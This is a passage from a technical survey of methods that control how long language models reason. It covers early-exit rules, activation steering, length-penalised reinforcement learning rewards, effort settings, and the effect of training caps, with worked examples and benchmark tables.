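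PUMA compares the trial answers $A_1$ and $A_2$ at two successive flagged steps. Their confidences, $C_1$ and $C_2$, are geometric means of the token probabilities. It stops if

$$C_1 > 0.98, \qquad A_2 = A_1, \qquad C_2 \ge C_1 - 0.03$$

A fallback rule also covers loops. After 50 steps, a run of redundant steps is enough to end the trace if any earlier trial answer had a confidence above 0.8.

Here is an invented trace for 17 × 24 that would run to 400 tokens if not stopped. It starts with the mistake 17 × 4 = 58 and corrects it between the first two checkpoints.

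| Checkpoint | Tokens so far | Trial answer | Confidence | Similarity to previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 398 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 120 | 408 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 180 | 408 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 240 | 408 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

If the three digits of 398 have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92, their average is 0.96, so DEER with a threshold of 0.95 stops at checkpoint 1 and gives the wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.98, it stops at checkpoint 3 with the right answer, as does a rule that waits for two matching answers. PUMA flags checkpoints 3 and 4. The answer is the same at both and the confidence falls by only 0.01, so PUMA stops at checkpoint 4. This saves 160 tokens, minus those used to generate the two trial answers.

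Min and colleagues compared the methods on MATH500, AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA, and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Each cell shows average accuracy and the change in tokens, including those spent on trial answers:

| Method | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | Llama-Nemotron, 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Answer Convergence | 35.1%, −81.9% | 21.9%, −83.7% | 23.2%, −90.9% |
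| Dynasor | 45.9%, −36.6% | 58.3%, +4.7% | 79.7%, −3.0% |
| DEER | 57.9%, −21.5% | 61.2%, +30.7% | 81.3%, −22.4% |
| PUMA | 60.2%, −35.6% | 64.7%, −20.1% | 82.5%, −28.2% |

Answer Convergence stops when consecutive trial answers agree. Its collapse suggests that models often repeat the same wrong guess early in a trace.

PUMA probably lowers accuracy a little, with a saving of 26.2% across all five models tested. Its average accuracy is higher than that of the full trace, but the average gives every benchmark equal weight, and much of the gain comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, all six of its scores were lower than with the full trace, by 0.2 to 2.7 points.

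PUMA's separate checks seem to matter. On the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell by 6.5 points without the confidence requirement, and by 4.1 points when the model gave a trial answer at every step, which also took 3.3 times as many of them. The loop fallback mostly saves tokens, because 53% to 68% of the traces it ended gave wrong answers both with and without it.

A judge model rated the shortened traces at 54.3 out of 100, compared with 44.1 for full traces. However, conciseness was one of the four criteria, and the completeness score fell slightly, from 67.6 to 64.8.

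### Where trial answers mislead

According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires them to write the closing marker by themselves after the trial answer. On MATH500, this condition alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence score alone.

High confidence can also come before the model has done any real work. Jayabahu and Adeleke tested a probe that looked only at the first token of the correct answer. On easy problems, when its confidence was high, the trace almost never contained the correct answer or the one the model would eventually give. The first token may be easy to guess from the usual format of answers.

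Thresholds don't transfer well between tasks. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), DEER's threshold of 0.95 cut one model's tokens by 20% on AIME 2025 and by 85% on LiveCodeBench. Long answers are part of the problem, because the many predictable tokens in a program raise the average probability. Suppose a trial answer has 100 tokens, of which 95 have a probability of 1 and five have a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.975, which is above the threshold, but the model would write exactly that program only about 3% of the time. Raising the threshold prevents some premature exits but saves fewer tokens.

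Trial answers also use tokens and time. On GPQA, Llama-Nemotron used more than four times as many tokens with DEER as with the full trace. To limit this overhead, *DoubtLess* (2026) re-ran DEER with at most ten trial answers per trace and ended any trace that reached 80% of the budget. Results on speed conflict. Yang, Si and colleagues measured 43% to 47% less waiting time with DEER on two benchmarks, while Min and colleagues found it slower than the full trace on both models they timed. The two groups used different software to run the models, which may explain part of the gap. On the two models Min and colleagues timed, PUMA ran 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast as the full trace.

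### When the closing marker doesn't stop the reasoning

A model can keep thinking after a program closes its trace. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often a model wrote a second closing marker after a program had inserted one. With the early-exit method DEER, this happened in 33.9% of QwQ-32B's responses and 16.3% of those from a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, but in less than 3% for two other models. The text between the two markers read like more of the trace, with "Wait" and further corrections. Second markers were more common when the early exit had cut more thinking.

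Koh and colleagues reduced the problem by making the model pay more attention to the inserted marker. For the distilled R1 model on MATH500, this cut the average answer section from 1,678 tokens to 777 in the 99 affected responses, but accuracy on those responses fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. DEER had evidently stopped many of these traces too early, and the hidden extra reasoning had been making up for it. Accuracy on the other 401 responses rose by about three points, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

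In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) applied budget forcing to the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. With 256 tokens of thinking, the model reached 95% of its unlimited accuracy on MATH500. This does not settle whether so few tokens of thinking are enough, because the limit applied only to the trace and the model could have continued its working in the answer. Its unlimited accuracy was also 62.5%, well below the 90.0% that Min and colleagues measured for the same model.

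### Predicting a trace that will not end

Oladri and colleagues also ran the model on 200 older AIME problems with a ceiling of 10,000 tokens. The 56.5% of traces that ended on their own took about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of them were right. The other 43.5% hit the ceiling, and only 11.5% of those were right. By these averages, the traces that didn't end used about two thirds of all the tokens, so a program that could detect them early would save many tokens.

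In a second run, the researchers trained probes to predict whether a trace would end, using the model's activations at nine points between 50 and 300 tokens into the trace. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random trace that ended as more likely to end than a random trace that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probes scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Classifiers that used only visible signs, such as repeated phrases and the model's uncertainty about the next token, scored between 0.53 and 0.60. The probes scored 0.035 higher on average, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

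Even these scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers replaced any AUC below 0.5 with one minus its value. At an AUC of about 0.61, a detector that caught half of the endless traces would also stop roughly a third of the good ones, nearly all of which would have been correct. The attention signs described earlier were a stronger warning, but they came later in the trace and mostly on provoked loops.

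### Steering the model towards stopping

Jayabahu and Adeleke tried to change the activations instead of only reading them. For problems that the same distilled model solved, they found the point at which it became and stayed confident in the first token of the correct answer. They averaged the activations after that point and subtracted the average from before it. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the halt vector. To steer the model, they add some of this direction to the activation $h_t$ at every token:

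$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \frac{\alpha}{100}\,\lVert \bar h \rVert\, \hat u$$

Here $\hat u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\lVert \bar h \rVert$ is the average size of an activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength as a percentage of that size.

Steering at layer 18 of 28 with a strength of 10 made the output 31% shorter but lowered accuracy from 72% to about 56%. Constant steering pushes the model to stop whether or not it has an answer.

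The researchers therefore trained the effect into the weights so that it would depend on the problem. For each training trace, they found the earliest point at which a forced answer was correct. They then adjusted the layers up to layer 18 so that the activations after this point matched the steered ones, and left the later layers unchanged. A simpler target, which only required a large component along the halt vector, disturbed the rest of the activation and made the output 43% longer in the most extreme case.

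Training on 24 problems shortened thinking by 20% to 24% on five test sets, while accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 points. The share of AIME traces that hit a limit of 16,000 tokens fell from 31–38% to 6–9%. The same training with a random direction made traces longer, so the halt vector itself seems to matter. The model also tended to cut more where more could be cut, with a correlation of 0.70, though the 95% interval is wide (0.25 to 0.85).

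But the method is fragile. A single training run on 150 problems reduced thinking by only 0.2%. All the results come from one model, and the training needs an answer key. Jayabahu and Adeleke don't claim a better trade-off between length and accuracy than DEER or a well-tuned length penalty, but their trained model avoids the extra computation of generating trial answers.

### Who can use these methods

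| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Request for brevity, effort setting | The prompt or the provider's settings |
| Budget forcing | Permission to write into the trace and have the model continue |
| Agreement between trial answers | The same, plus the text of the trial answers |
| DEER | The same, plus the running trace and token probabilities |
| PUMA | The same as DEER, plus a separate embedding model |
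| Probes, attention changes, steering | The model's activations, which in practice means its weights |
| Trained-in halt vector | The weights, and the means to train them |

Anyone who runs an open model can use all of these methods. With a commercial model that hides its raw trace, only the provider can use those below the first row. Users can still set the effort low and retry at a higher setting when a check fails.

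## How can a model be trained to think for the right length?

Stopping a reasoning trace from outside requires access to the running model. Training can build length control into the model's weights, so that it also works for users who can only send a prompt. Most training methods add a length term to the outcome reward. They differ mainly in what they compare a trace's length with: a length given in the prompt, the other rollouts for the same problem, a fixed cap, or the model's earlier correct attempts.

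### Obeying a length stated in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a sentence such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to every training problem, with a random number between 100 and 4,000. For a response of $L$ tokens and a target of $n$, the reward was

$$r = c - 0.0003\,|n - L|$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7. Falling short costs as much as running over, so the model learns to fill the space even when it could have finished sooner.

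This reward produced a model called L1-Exact. A second, shorter round of training turned it into L1-Max, which treats the number as a ceiling:

$$r = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n - L) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

Here "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a right answer of exactly the target length scores 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens shorter scores 0.8, and one that is 1,000 tokens longer scores 0.2. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so a short answer is rewarded only if it is right. In the exact version, the score of a wrong answer also depends on its length, and a wrong answer can outscore a right one. If the prompt asks for 500 tokens, a right answer of 3,900 tokens scores −0.02, while a wrong answer of exactly 500 tokens scores 0.

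Training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and further trained on mathematics. The average response length was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics problems, but off by 20% to 40% on other kinds of question. These figures compare the average over a whole test set with the target, so single responses may miss by more.

At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing did on the same starting model. Budget forcing often cuts a trace off mid-step, while L1 has learned to fit its reasoning within the limit. L1-Exact scored about one point below a version trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length requests. L1-Max matched that version, often with far fewer tokens than L1-Exact.

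L1-Max also averaged 47.8% on four sets of mathematics problems, using 816 tokens per response, while GPT-4o averaged 45.6% using 840. That is impressive for such a small model, though L1 had trained on competition mathematics and GPT-4o is a general model. The experiments don't show whether the method works for traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

With L1, the user has to know a sensible number. The alternative is to let the model's own attempts set the standard. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared each rollout with the shortest and longest in its group:

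$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{L_i - L_{\text{short}}}{L_{\text{long}} - L_{\text{short}}}$$

A right answer receives $\lambda_i$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives $\lambda_i$ if $\lambda_i$ is negative, and 0 otherwise. Moonshot multiplied this length reward by a weight and added it to the outcome reward. The table shows four invented rollouts with a weight of 1. The last column applies GRPO's formula to the totals, although Moonshot used a related algorithm.

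| Rollout | $\lambda_i$ | Length reward | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | +1.59 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | +0.09 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1.03 |

The long right answer still scores higher than both wrong ones because wrong answers can't earn the bonus for brevity. If they could, a wrong answer that was the shortest in its group would score 0.5, the same as the longest right one.

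But the long right answer gets almost no advantage for being right. Without the length reward, its advantage would have been +1. If more answers in the group were right, its reward would fall below the group's average, and training would make it less probable.

Moonshot turned on the length reward only after a period of ordinary training, because the reward slowed learning at the start. A version of the model trained for short answers scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with 3,272 tokens on average, while the full-length model scored 77.5%.

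Other researchers have had less success with this reward. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) added it to GRPO on three Qwen3 models. Compared with GRPO alone, traces were 3% shorter on one model and 2% and 4% longer on the other two, and accuracy changed by a point or less.

### A soft penalty near the cap

With a plain outcome reward, a sound argument that runs 50 tokens past the maximum rollout length earns the same as nonsense. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces this sudden drop with a slope. With a cap of $M$ tokens and a slope $w$ tokens wide, the extra term is

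$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le M - w \\ \dfrac{(M - w) - L}{w} & M - w < L \le M \\ -1 & L > M \end{cases}$$

DAPO set $M$ to 20,480 and $w$ to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −0.5 at 18,432. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, so a right answer just under the cap still scores about 0, more than a short wrong answer. Adding the penalty to a training recipe that already included two other changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%. The penalty was meant to make training steadier, and it does not reward shortening traces that are already below 16,384 tokens.

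Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, measured how much the starting point of such a penalty matters. Their models choose among listed options and give each a probability. The reward was the improvement in these probabilities after thinking, minus 0.0001 for every token beyond a soft budget. A hard limit of 4,096 tokens applied throughout. These are the results for the model with 4 billion parameters:

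| Soft budget in training | Traces that ended | Average tokens | Accuracy, general questions | Accuracy, calculation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89.5% | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| 512 | 99.7% | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.3% | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| 3,072 | 99.3% | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No penalty | 91.6% | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |

The first three columns of results come from the general questions. In the last column, a model scores a point only if it solves both of two nearly identical calculation problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote about 2,100 tokens on each of these problems, so a budget of 512 tokens cut working it needed. Results from the general questions alone would not have shown this.

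The penalty also reduced the number of runaway traces. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the share of traces that ended rose from 45.9% to 93.9%, and the average length fell from 2,494 to 868 tokens. Accuracy on the general questions stayed at about 80%, and on the calculation pairs it rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. In a test on an earlier version, the researchers replaced the reward for better probabilities with random noise and kept the length penalty. Nearly all traces still ended, so the penalty must have taught the model to stop.

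### Collapse into answers that are too short

A length penalty can also make a model stop before it has solved the problem. *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace that shrank from 258 tokens to 28 under a penalty that treated all problems alike. The model skipped reasoning it needed and got the answer wrong. With another penalty, based on how far each rollout's length was from its group's average, training accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps.

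Two features of these rewards make collapse more likely. The first is that they penalize length relative to the group, so the longest rollout still loses reward however short the rollouts become.

The second is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can turn a tiny penalty into a strong signal. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are right and lose 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 of reward for their length. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. When two rollouts are right and two are wrong, correctness alone gives advantages of +1 and −1. A penalty ten times smaller would give the all-right group the same advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

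The same arithmetic applies when all four rollouts are wrong. If wrong answers are also penalized for length, the shortest one receives the strongest reinforcement, and the model learns to give up quickly on problems it can't yet solve. This would lower accuracy most on hard problems, and Feng and colleagues found such a pattern. A model trained without their safeguards solved 96% of the easiest MATH500 problems and 7% of the hardest. The exact values may be unreliable, because the same comparison gives the original model 77% on the second-hardest level, which is hard to reconcile with its 92.8% overall.

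Tests of Moonshot's reward on Qwen3 show that collapse isn't inevitable. The weight of the penalty, the length of training and the starting model probably all matter. As precautions, Zhuang and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that small differences in reward led to small updates, and they gave no reward to traces that ended within eight tokens. Even so, in the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of rollouts with fewer than 16 tokens rose from 1% to 3%.

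### Penalising length where the model already succeeds

A more thorough remedy is to make the penalty depend on how well the model is doing on each problem. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), by the Nanbeige LLM Lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes one such design. Before this stage of training, the lab collected the model's earlier correct attempts at each problem and took their median length as the budget $b$. The reward is then

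$$r = c - \alpha\, p \cdot \text{clip}\left(\frac{L - b}{M - b},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts in the current group that are right, $M$ is the maximum rollout length, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Take a budget of 4,000 tokens, a maximum of 20,000 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 (all three invented). A right answer then earns:

| Length | If 7 of 8 rollouts are right | If 1 of 8 is right |
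|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.56 | 0.94 |

On a problem the model usually solves, a long answer loses a good part of its reward. On one it rarely solves, the penalty for length is small, and if every rollout fails there is no penalty, so the model can't gain by giving shorter wrong answers. Since the budget stays fixed, the pressure to shorten answers also ends once all rollouts fit within it.

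The strength $\alpha$ has to stay below 1 so that the penalty is always smaller than the point for being right, and every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, a right answer of 20,000 tokens on the easier problem would score −0.75, while a short wrong answer would score 0. Training would then favour a quick guess over a slow solution.

The lab alternated phases with and without this penalty so that the model could still explore longer solutions. The lab reports no separate results for the penalty. An earlier stage had already shortened the output by rewarding complete, well-formed responses and discouraging repetition. Over that stage, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 65.5% to 72.1% and average output fell from 25,905 tokens to 15,182.

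Feng and colleagues did measure the effect of taking difficulty into account. Their method, PACE, uses the same kind of comparison with the shortest and longest rollouts as Moonshot, but multiplies the penalty by a factor that grows with the success rate:

$$r = c - \left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi p}{2}\right)\frac{L - L_{\text{short}}}{L_{\text{long}} - L_{\text{short}}}$$

The factor is 0.02 when one rollout in eight is right and 0.80 when seven are. PACE also protects the start of the trace. At first, the program supplies up to 512 opening tokens from one of the original model's own short solutions, and it reduces this number to zero over 100 training steps. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 were:

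| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.7%, 12,228 tokens | 92.8%, 3,832 tokens |
| PACE | 52.7%, 5,525 tokens | 93.1%, 1,490 tokens |
| PACE without the difficulty factor | 42.5%, 5,396 tokens | 80.2%, 1,414 tokens |
| PACE without supplied openings | 45.6%, 4,952 tokens | 90.2%, 1,351 tokens |

The three trained versions write traces of similar length, but their accuracy on MATH500 differs by up to 13 points, so what a model cuts matters at least as much as how much it cuts. According to a judge model's labels, the share of steps in PACE's traces that moved the solution forward rose from 61.5% to 72.5% during training, while reflection and checking became less common. With longer supplied openings of 1,024 tokens, some openings already contained the answer, and accuracy on MATH500 fell to 90.3%.

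Getting such a formula wrong is easy. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a problem's difficulty $d$, between 0.2 and 1.8, mainly from the length of a strong model's solution. A right answer earns $1 - \lambda$ and a wrong one $-0.2 - \lambda$, with

$$\lambda = \min\left(0.5,\ \frac{L}{9000}\right)(d + 0.8)$$

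The length penalty is meant to spare hard problems, but the printed formula penalises length more as the difficulty $d$ rises. On the hardest problems, a right answer of 4,500 tokens or more scores −0.30, which is worse than the −0.23 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens. The paper still reports much shorter responses without a loss of accuracy, perhaps because training stopped after 60 steps.

### Cutting what comes after the answer

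All these penalties apply to the whole rollout, including the steps that solved the problem. Wei and colleagues target only the text after the answer. They had noticed that in an ordinary GRPO run, correct rollouts repeated their final answer more often than incorrect rollouts for the same problem. GRPO reinforces everything in a successful rollout, so it reinforced the repetition too.

Their method, dynamic rollout editing, works on the rollouts during training:

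1. A program with access to the answer key finds the first sentence at which the trace contains the right answer.
2. From there on, it tries adding "Final Answer" after each sentence. It cuts the trace at the first place where the model responds with the right answer and closes its thinking.
3. The model writes a new answer section. If that is also right, the edited rollout joins the group next to the original.
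4. Edited rollouts score 1, other right ones 0, and wrong ones −1.

Suppose a trace for 17 × 24 reaches 408 and then checks the answer another way. The edited copy stops at 408 and scores 1, while the original scores 0. The original's lower score would count against the opening steps that both share, so the researchers leave those steps out when they update the model on the original.

They compared the method with GRPO alone and with *S-GRPO* (2025), which rewards brevity step by step. S-GRPO cuts one trace at several points and forces an answer at each. The first right answer earns the full reward, and each later right answer earns half as much as the one before. The table gives average accuracy and thinking tokens over three years of AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench:

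| Training | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8%, 17,407 | 63.6%, 13,609 | 80.8%, 14,572 |
| GRPO | 71.5%, 16,739 | 63.2%, 13,365 | 78.7%, 13,238 |
| S-GRPO | 71.5%, 18,059 | 62.2%, 14,777 | 78.9%, 15,897 |
| Rollout editing | 72.3%, 12,545 | 63.9%, 10,572 | 79.8%, 10,979 |

Rollout editing cut token use by 22% to 28%. Accuracy stayed level on the two smaller models and fell by a point on the largest, where every kind of training lowered accuracy somewhat. Most of the reduction was in text after the first right answer. The reduction was smaller on programming problems, at 8% to 17%, probably because all the training problems were mathematical.

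S-GRPO made traces longer here, although its developers reported that it cut tokens by 35% to 61% and raised accuracy. Both groups tested Qwen3-8B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference in results.

A model taught to stop at its first right answer may stop at a wrong one outside training, where it has no answer key. Judging by the accuracy figures, this rarely happened. Some edits also discourage the model from giving up a right answer, because when a rollout finds the right answer and later abandons it, the edited copy keeps it.

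### Learning whether to think at all

For an easy question, the best trace may be an empty one. *AdaptThink* (2025) trains a model to make this choice. If the first token the model writes is the closing marker, it skips the trace and goes straight to the answer section, where it can still show brief working. Each rollout's advantage is

$$A = c - \bar{c}_{\text{ref}} + 0.05\, s$$

where $s$ is 1 if the model skipped the trace and 0 if not, and $\bar{c}_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average score on the problem. Skipping pays when it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than five percentage points. An ordinary reasoning model almost never skips its trace, so it would have no examples to learn from. AdaptThink therefore starts half of the training rollouts with the closing marker.

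When Feng and colleagues tested AdaptThink on four sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model used 28% fewer tokens and its average accuracy went from 68.9% to 69.1%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 42% fewer tokens and its average accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.0%. On primary-school problems, the larger model used 41% fewer tokens but lost 1.2 points of accuracy. ThinkSwitcher, which leaves the choice to a separate trained module, doubled the tokens used on those problems, from 687 to 1,389.

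The StartLux models use a fixed rule, not a learned one, to decide whether to think. They first give a probability for each option without thinking, and they think only if no option reaches 0.9. On 7,800 test questions, the largest model answered 39% directly and got 96% of those right. On the rest, thinking raised accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 wrong answers and making 94 right answers wrong. The rule needs a list of options with reliable probabilities, so it doesn't suit tasks like writing a mathematical proof or a computer program.

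### How models learn effort settings

Users of commercial models usually control the length of reasoning by picking an effort setting. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss (2025) to follow a setting written in the instructions, such as "Reasoning: low". In *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the Korean company NAVER trained length control in a separate stage, after reinforcement learning on checked answers.

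One way to train the settings is to vary them during reinforcement learning. The AI company Reflection describes this method in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a large open model for programming and other agentic work. For each rollout, it receives an effort value that sets the token budget. A rollout that exhausts its budget ends there and earns no reward for correctness. Every rollout also receives a penalty proportional to its length, so the shorter of two correct answers scores higher. The model thus learns how much work to do at each effort value.

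On the DeepSWE programming tasks, Beam at an effort value of 512 solved 35% of tasks about four fifths of the way through the run and 41% at the end. At similar output lengths, it solved more tasks after reinforcement learning than before. Output length, which commonly grows during reinforcement learning, hardly grew. In the second half of the run, the median length varied by less than 5% as long as the mix of tasks stayed the same.

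The length penalty also applies to failed attempts, so Beam is penalized less for failing quickly than for failing slowly. Reflection had removed tasks on which almost every attempt failed, which probably reduced the incentive to give up.

In *ORBIT*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2026) train each setting separately and then combine them. They first train the model with a generous token cap and an ordinary outcome reward. Then they halve the cap and train again, three times, keeping a copy of the model from each stage. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the caps were 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Cutting the cap too sharply can cause collapse, because few right answers fit under it and the model falls back on the shortest trivial solutions.

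The four copies then become teachers for a single student. The researchers average the teachers' weights to get a starting point, and the student writes its own attempts under a prompt for one of the settings. Training moves the student's probability for every token towards that of the matching teacher. The student thus practises on text it would really write, including its own mistakes, which it couldn't do by imitating finished traces. The results were:

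| Setting | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.1%, 18,300 tokens | 74.4%, 4,400 tokens | 70.3%, 15,800 tokens |
| Low | 46.8%, 3,800 | 71.7%, 1,100 | 54.0%, 2,700 |
| Mid | 61.0%, 7,500 | 72.8%, 1,900 | 61.4%, 5,300 |
| High | 69.2%, 11,000 | 73.5%, 2,800 | 66.2%, 8,000 |
| Xhigh | 78.2%, 17,400 | 74.5%, 5,400 | 71.7%, 13,500 |

The low setting cuts token use by three quarters on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and lowers accuracy by less than three points. On AIME it cuts token use by about as much but lowers accuracy by 30 points. A weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 benefited more from the training itself. Even at the low setting, it averaged 26.5%, against 25.0% for the original model, and used 2,000 tokens instead of 15,200.

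Liang and colleagues also tried training all four settings at once, each with its own prompt and cap. The three higher settings became nearly identical. They argue that this was partly because rollouts cut off by the caps dominated the training signal, so the pressure to be brief under the low setting spread to the others. Joint training doesn't always make settings merge, since Reflection trained its effort values together and Beam kept improving as the requested effort rose.

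## What does a model lose when it is trained to think less?

Reasoning traces can shrink even without a length penalty. Most training runs cap the length of rollouts to save money, and a model's traces can stay short after the cap is lifted. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) showed this by testing models at budgets far above their training caps.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on competition mathematics, with a cap of either 4k or 8k tokens (k stands for thousand). A rollout that reached the cap without an answer scored zero. These are the percentages correct on AIME 2024 and 2025, with the trained models' figures averaged over three runs:

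| Token budget in the test | Original model | Trained with 4k cap | Trained with 8k cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 1.1 | 35.9 | 24.3 |
| 8k | 7.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| 16k | 38.9 | 47.6 | 53.7 |
| 32k | 65.6 | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| 64k | 78.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| Average tokens written at 64k | 27,300 | 5,000 | 6,200 |

The model trained with a 4k cap scores 34.8 points higher than the original at 4k, but 30.2 points lower at 64k. A developer who tested only at 4k would miss that loss. The original keeps improving as its budget grows, while the trained models hardly use the extra budget, which Zavidnyi and colleagues call budget internalization.

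Two other model families showed the same reversal. Trained with a 2k cap, Gemma4-E2B scored 14.8 points above its original at 2k but 20.6 below it at 16k, and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B scored 12.6 above at 2k but 13.1 below at 16k. The reversal occurred in all 18 runs. It also appeared when the researchers trained on 104 kinds of computer-generated puzzles instead of mathematics, where Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at 2k and lost 10.6 at 16k.

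### Finishing in time and solving in fewer tokens

The original model scores almost nothing at 4k mainly because it runs out of tokens before it answers. The researchers therefore also used budget forcing to make it answer at the limit. The trained model in this table had the 4k cap:

| Benchmark | Original, 4k | Original with forced answer, 4k | Trained, 4k | Original, 64k | Trained, 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
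| AIME | 1.1 | 9.4 | 35.9 | 78.3 | 48.1 |
| GPQA | 3.7 | 60.3 | 67.2 | 78.3 | 69.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.7 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 35.4 |

On GPQA, forcing an answer achieves most of the gain without training, so training mostly taught the model to finish in time. On AIME, it achieves only about a quarter of the gain, so the trained model must also have learned to solve problems in fewer tokens.

The loss at 64k is much smaller outside mathematics. The model trained with the 8k cap lost only 2.2 points on GPQA and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench, while its average response shrank from about 11,200 tokens to 4,600 on GPQA and from 38,300 to 8,300 on LiveCodeBench. Nemotron trained with a 2k cap beat its original by 4.0 points on GPQA. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that the effect is harmful on problems that need long reasoning and useful where the original model overthinks.

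The coding comparison probably understates the loss, though. Even at 64k, the original model ran out of tokens in 45% of its LiveCodeBench responses, which counted as failures. When the researchers forced an answer in those cases, it scored 54.3%, 11 points above the model trained with the 8k cap.

### Why a training cap has this effect

The researchers attribute the effect mainly to how training treats rollouts truncated at the cap. Suppose a problem takes 12,000 tokens to solve carefully and the cap is 8,000. Seven rollouts work carefully and reach the cap before finishing, while an eighth takes a shortcut that happens to give the right answer. GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of +2.65 and each careful rollout −0.38, so training makes careful work less probable, although it would have succeeded with a higher cap.

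To test this, they changed one part of the training at a time, with the cap at 8k and one run per version. The figures are again percentages correct on AIME:

| Training | Tested at 8k | Tested at 64k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Easier problems | 20.7 | 72.0 |
| Harder problems | 43.3 | 54.6 |
| Truncated rollouts left out of the update | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| DAPO's soft penalty near the cap | 44.2 | 50.0 |
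| Forced answers for truncated rollouts | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| Dr. GRPO's constant divisor | 48.4 | 55.6 |
| Weak pull towards the original model | 47.1 | 56.2 |
| Strong pull towards the original model | 32.4 | 70.1 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about ten points, so only the large differences mean much. No version kept both the gain at 8k and the original's accuracy at 64k.

The easier problems were primary-school word problems. The original model exceeded 8k tokens on 24% of them, compared with 79% of the standard training problems. With fewer truncated rollouts, the model trained on the easier problems lost less at 64k but also gained less at 8k.

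Leaving truncated rollouts out of the update helped little, presumably because the model still learned only from short solutions. Forcing an answer removed almost all of the loss, and the gain as well. A likely reason is that rewarding forced answers does little to teach the model to finish by itself, and the test at 8k didn't force an answer. Dr. GRPO's correction made almost no difference, so dividing by response length isn't the cause here.

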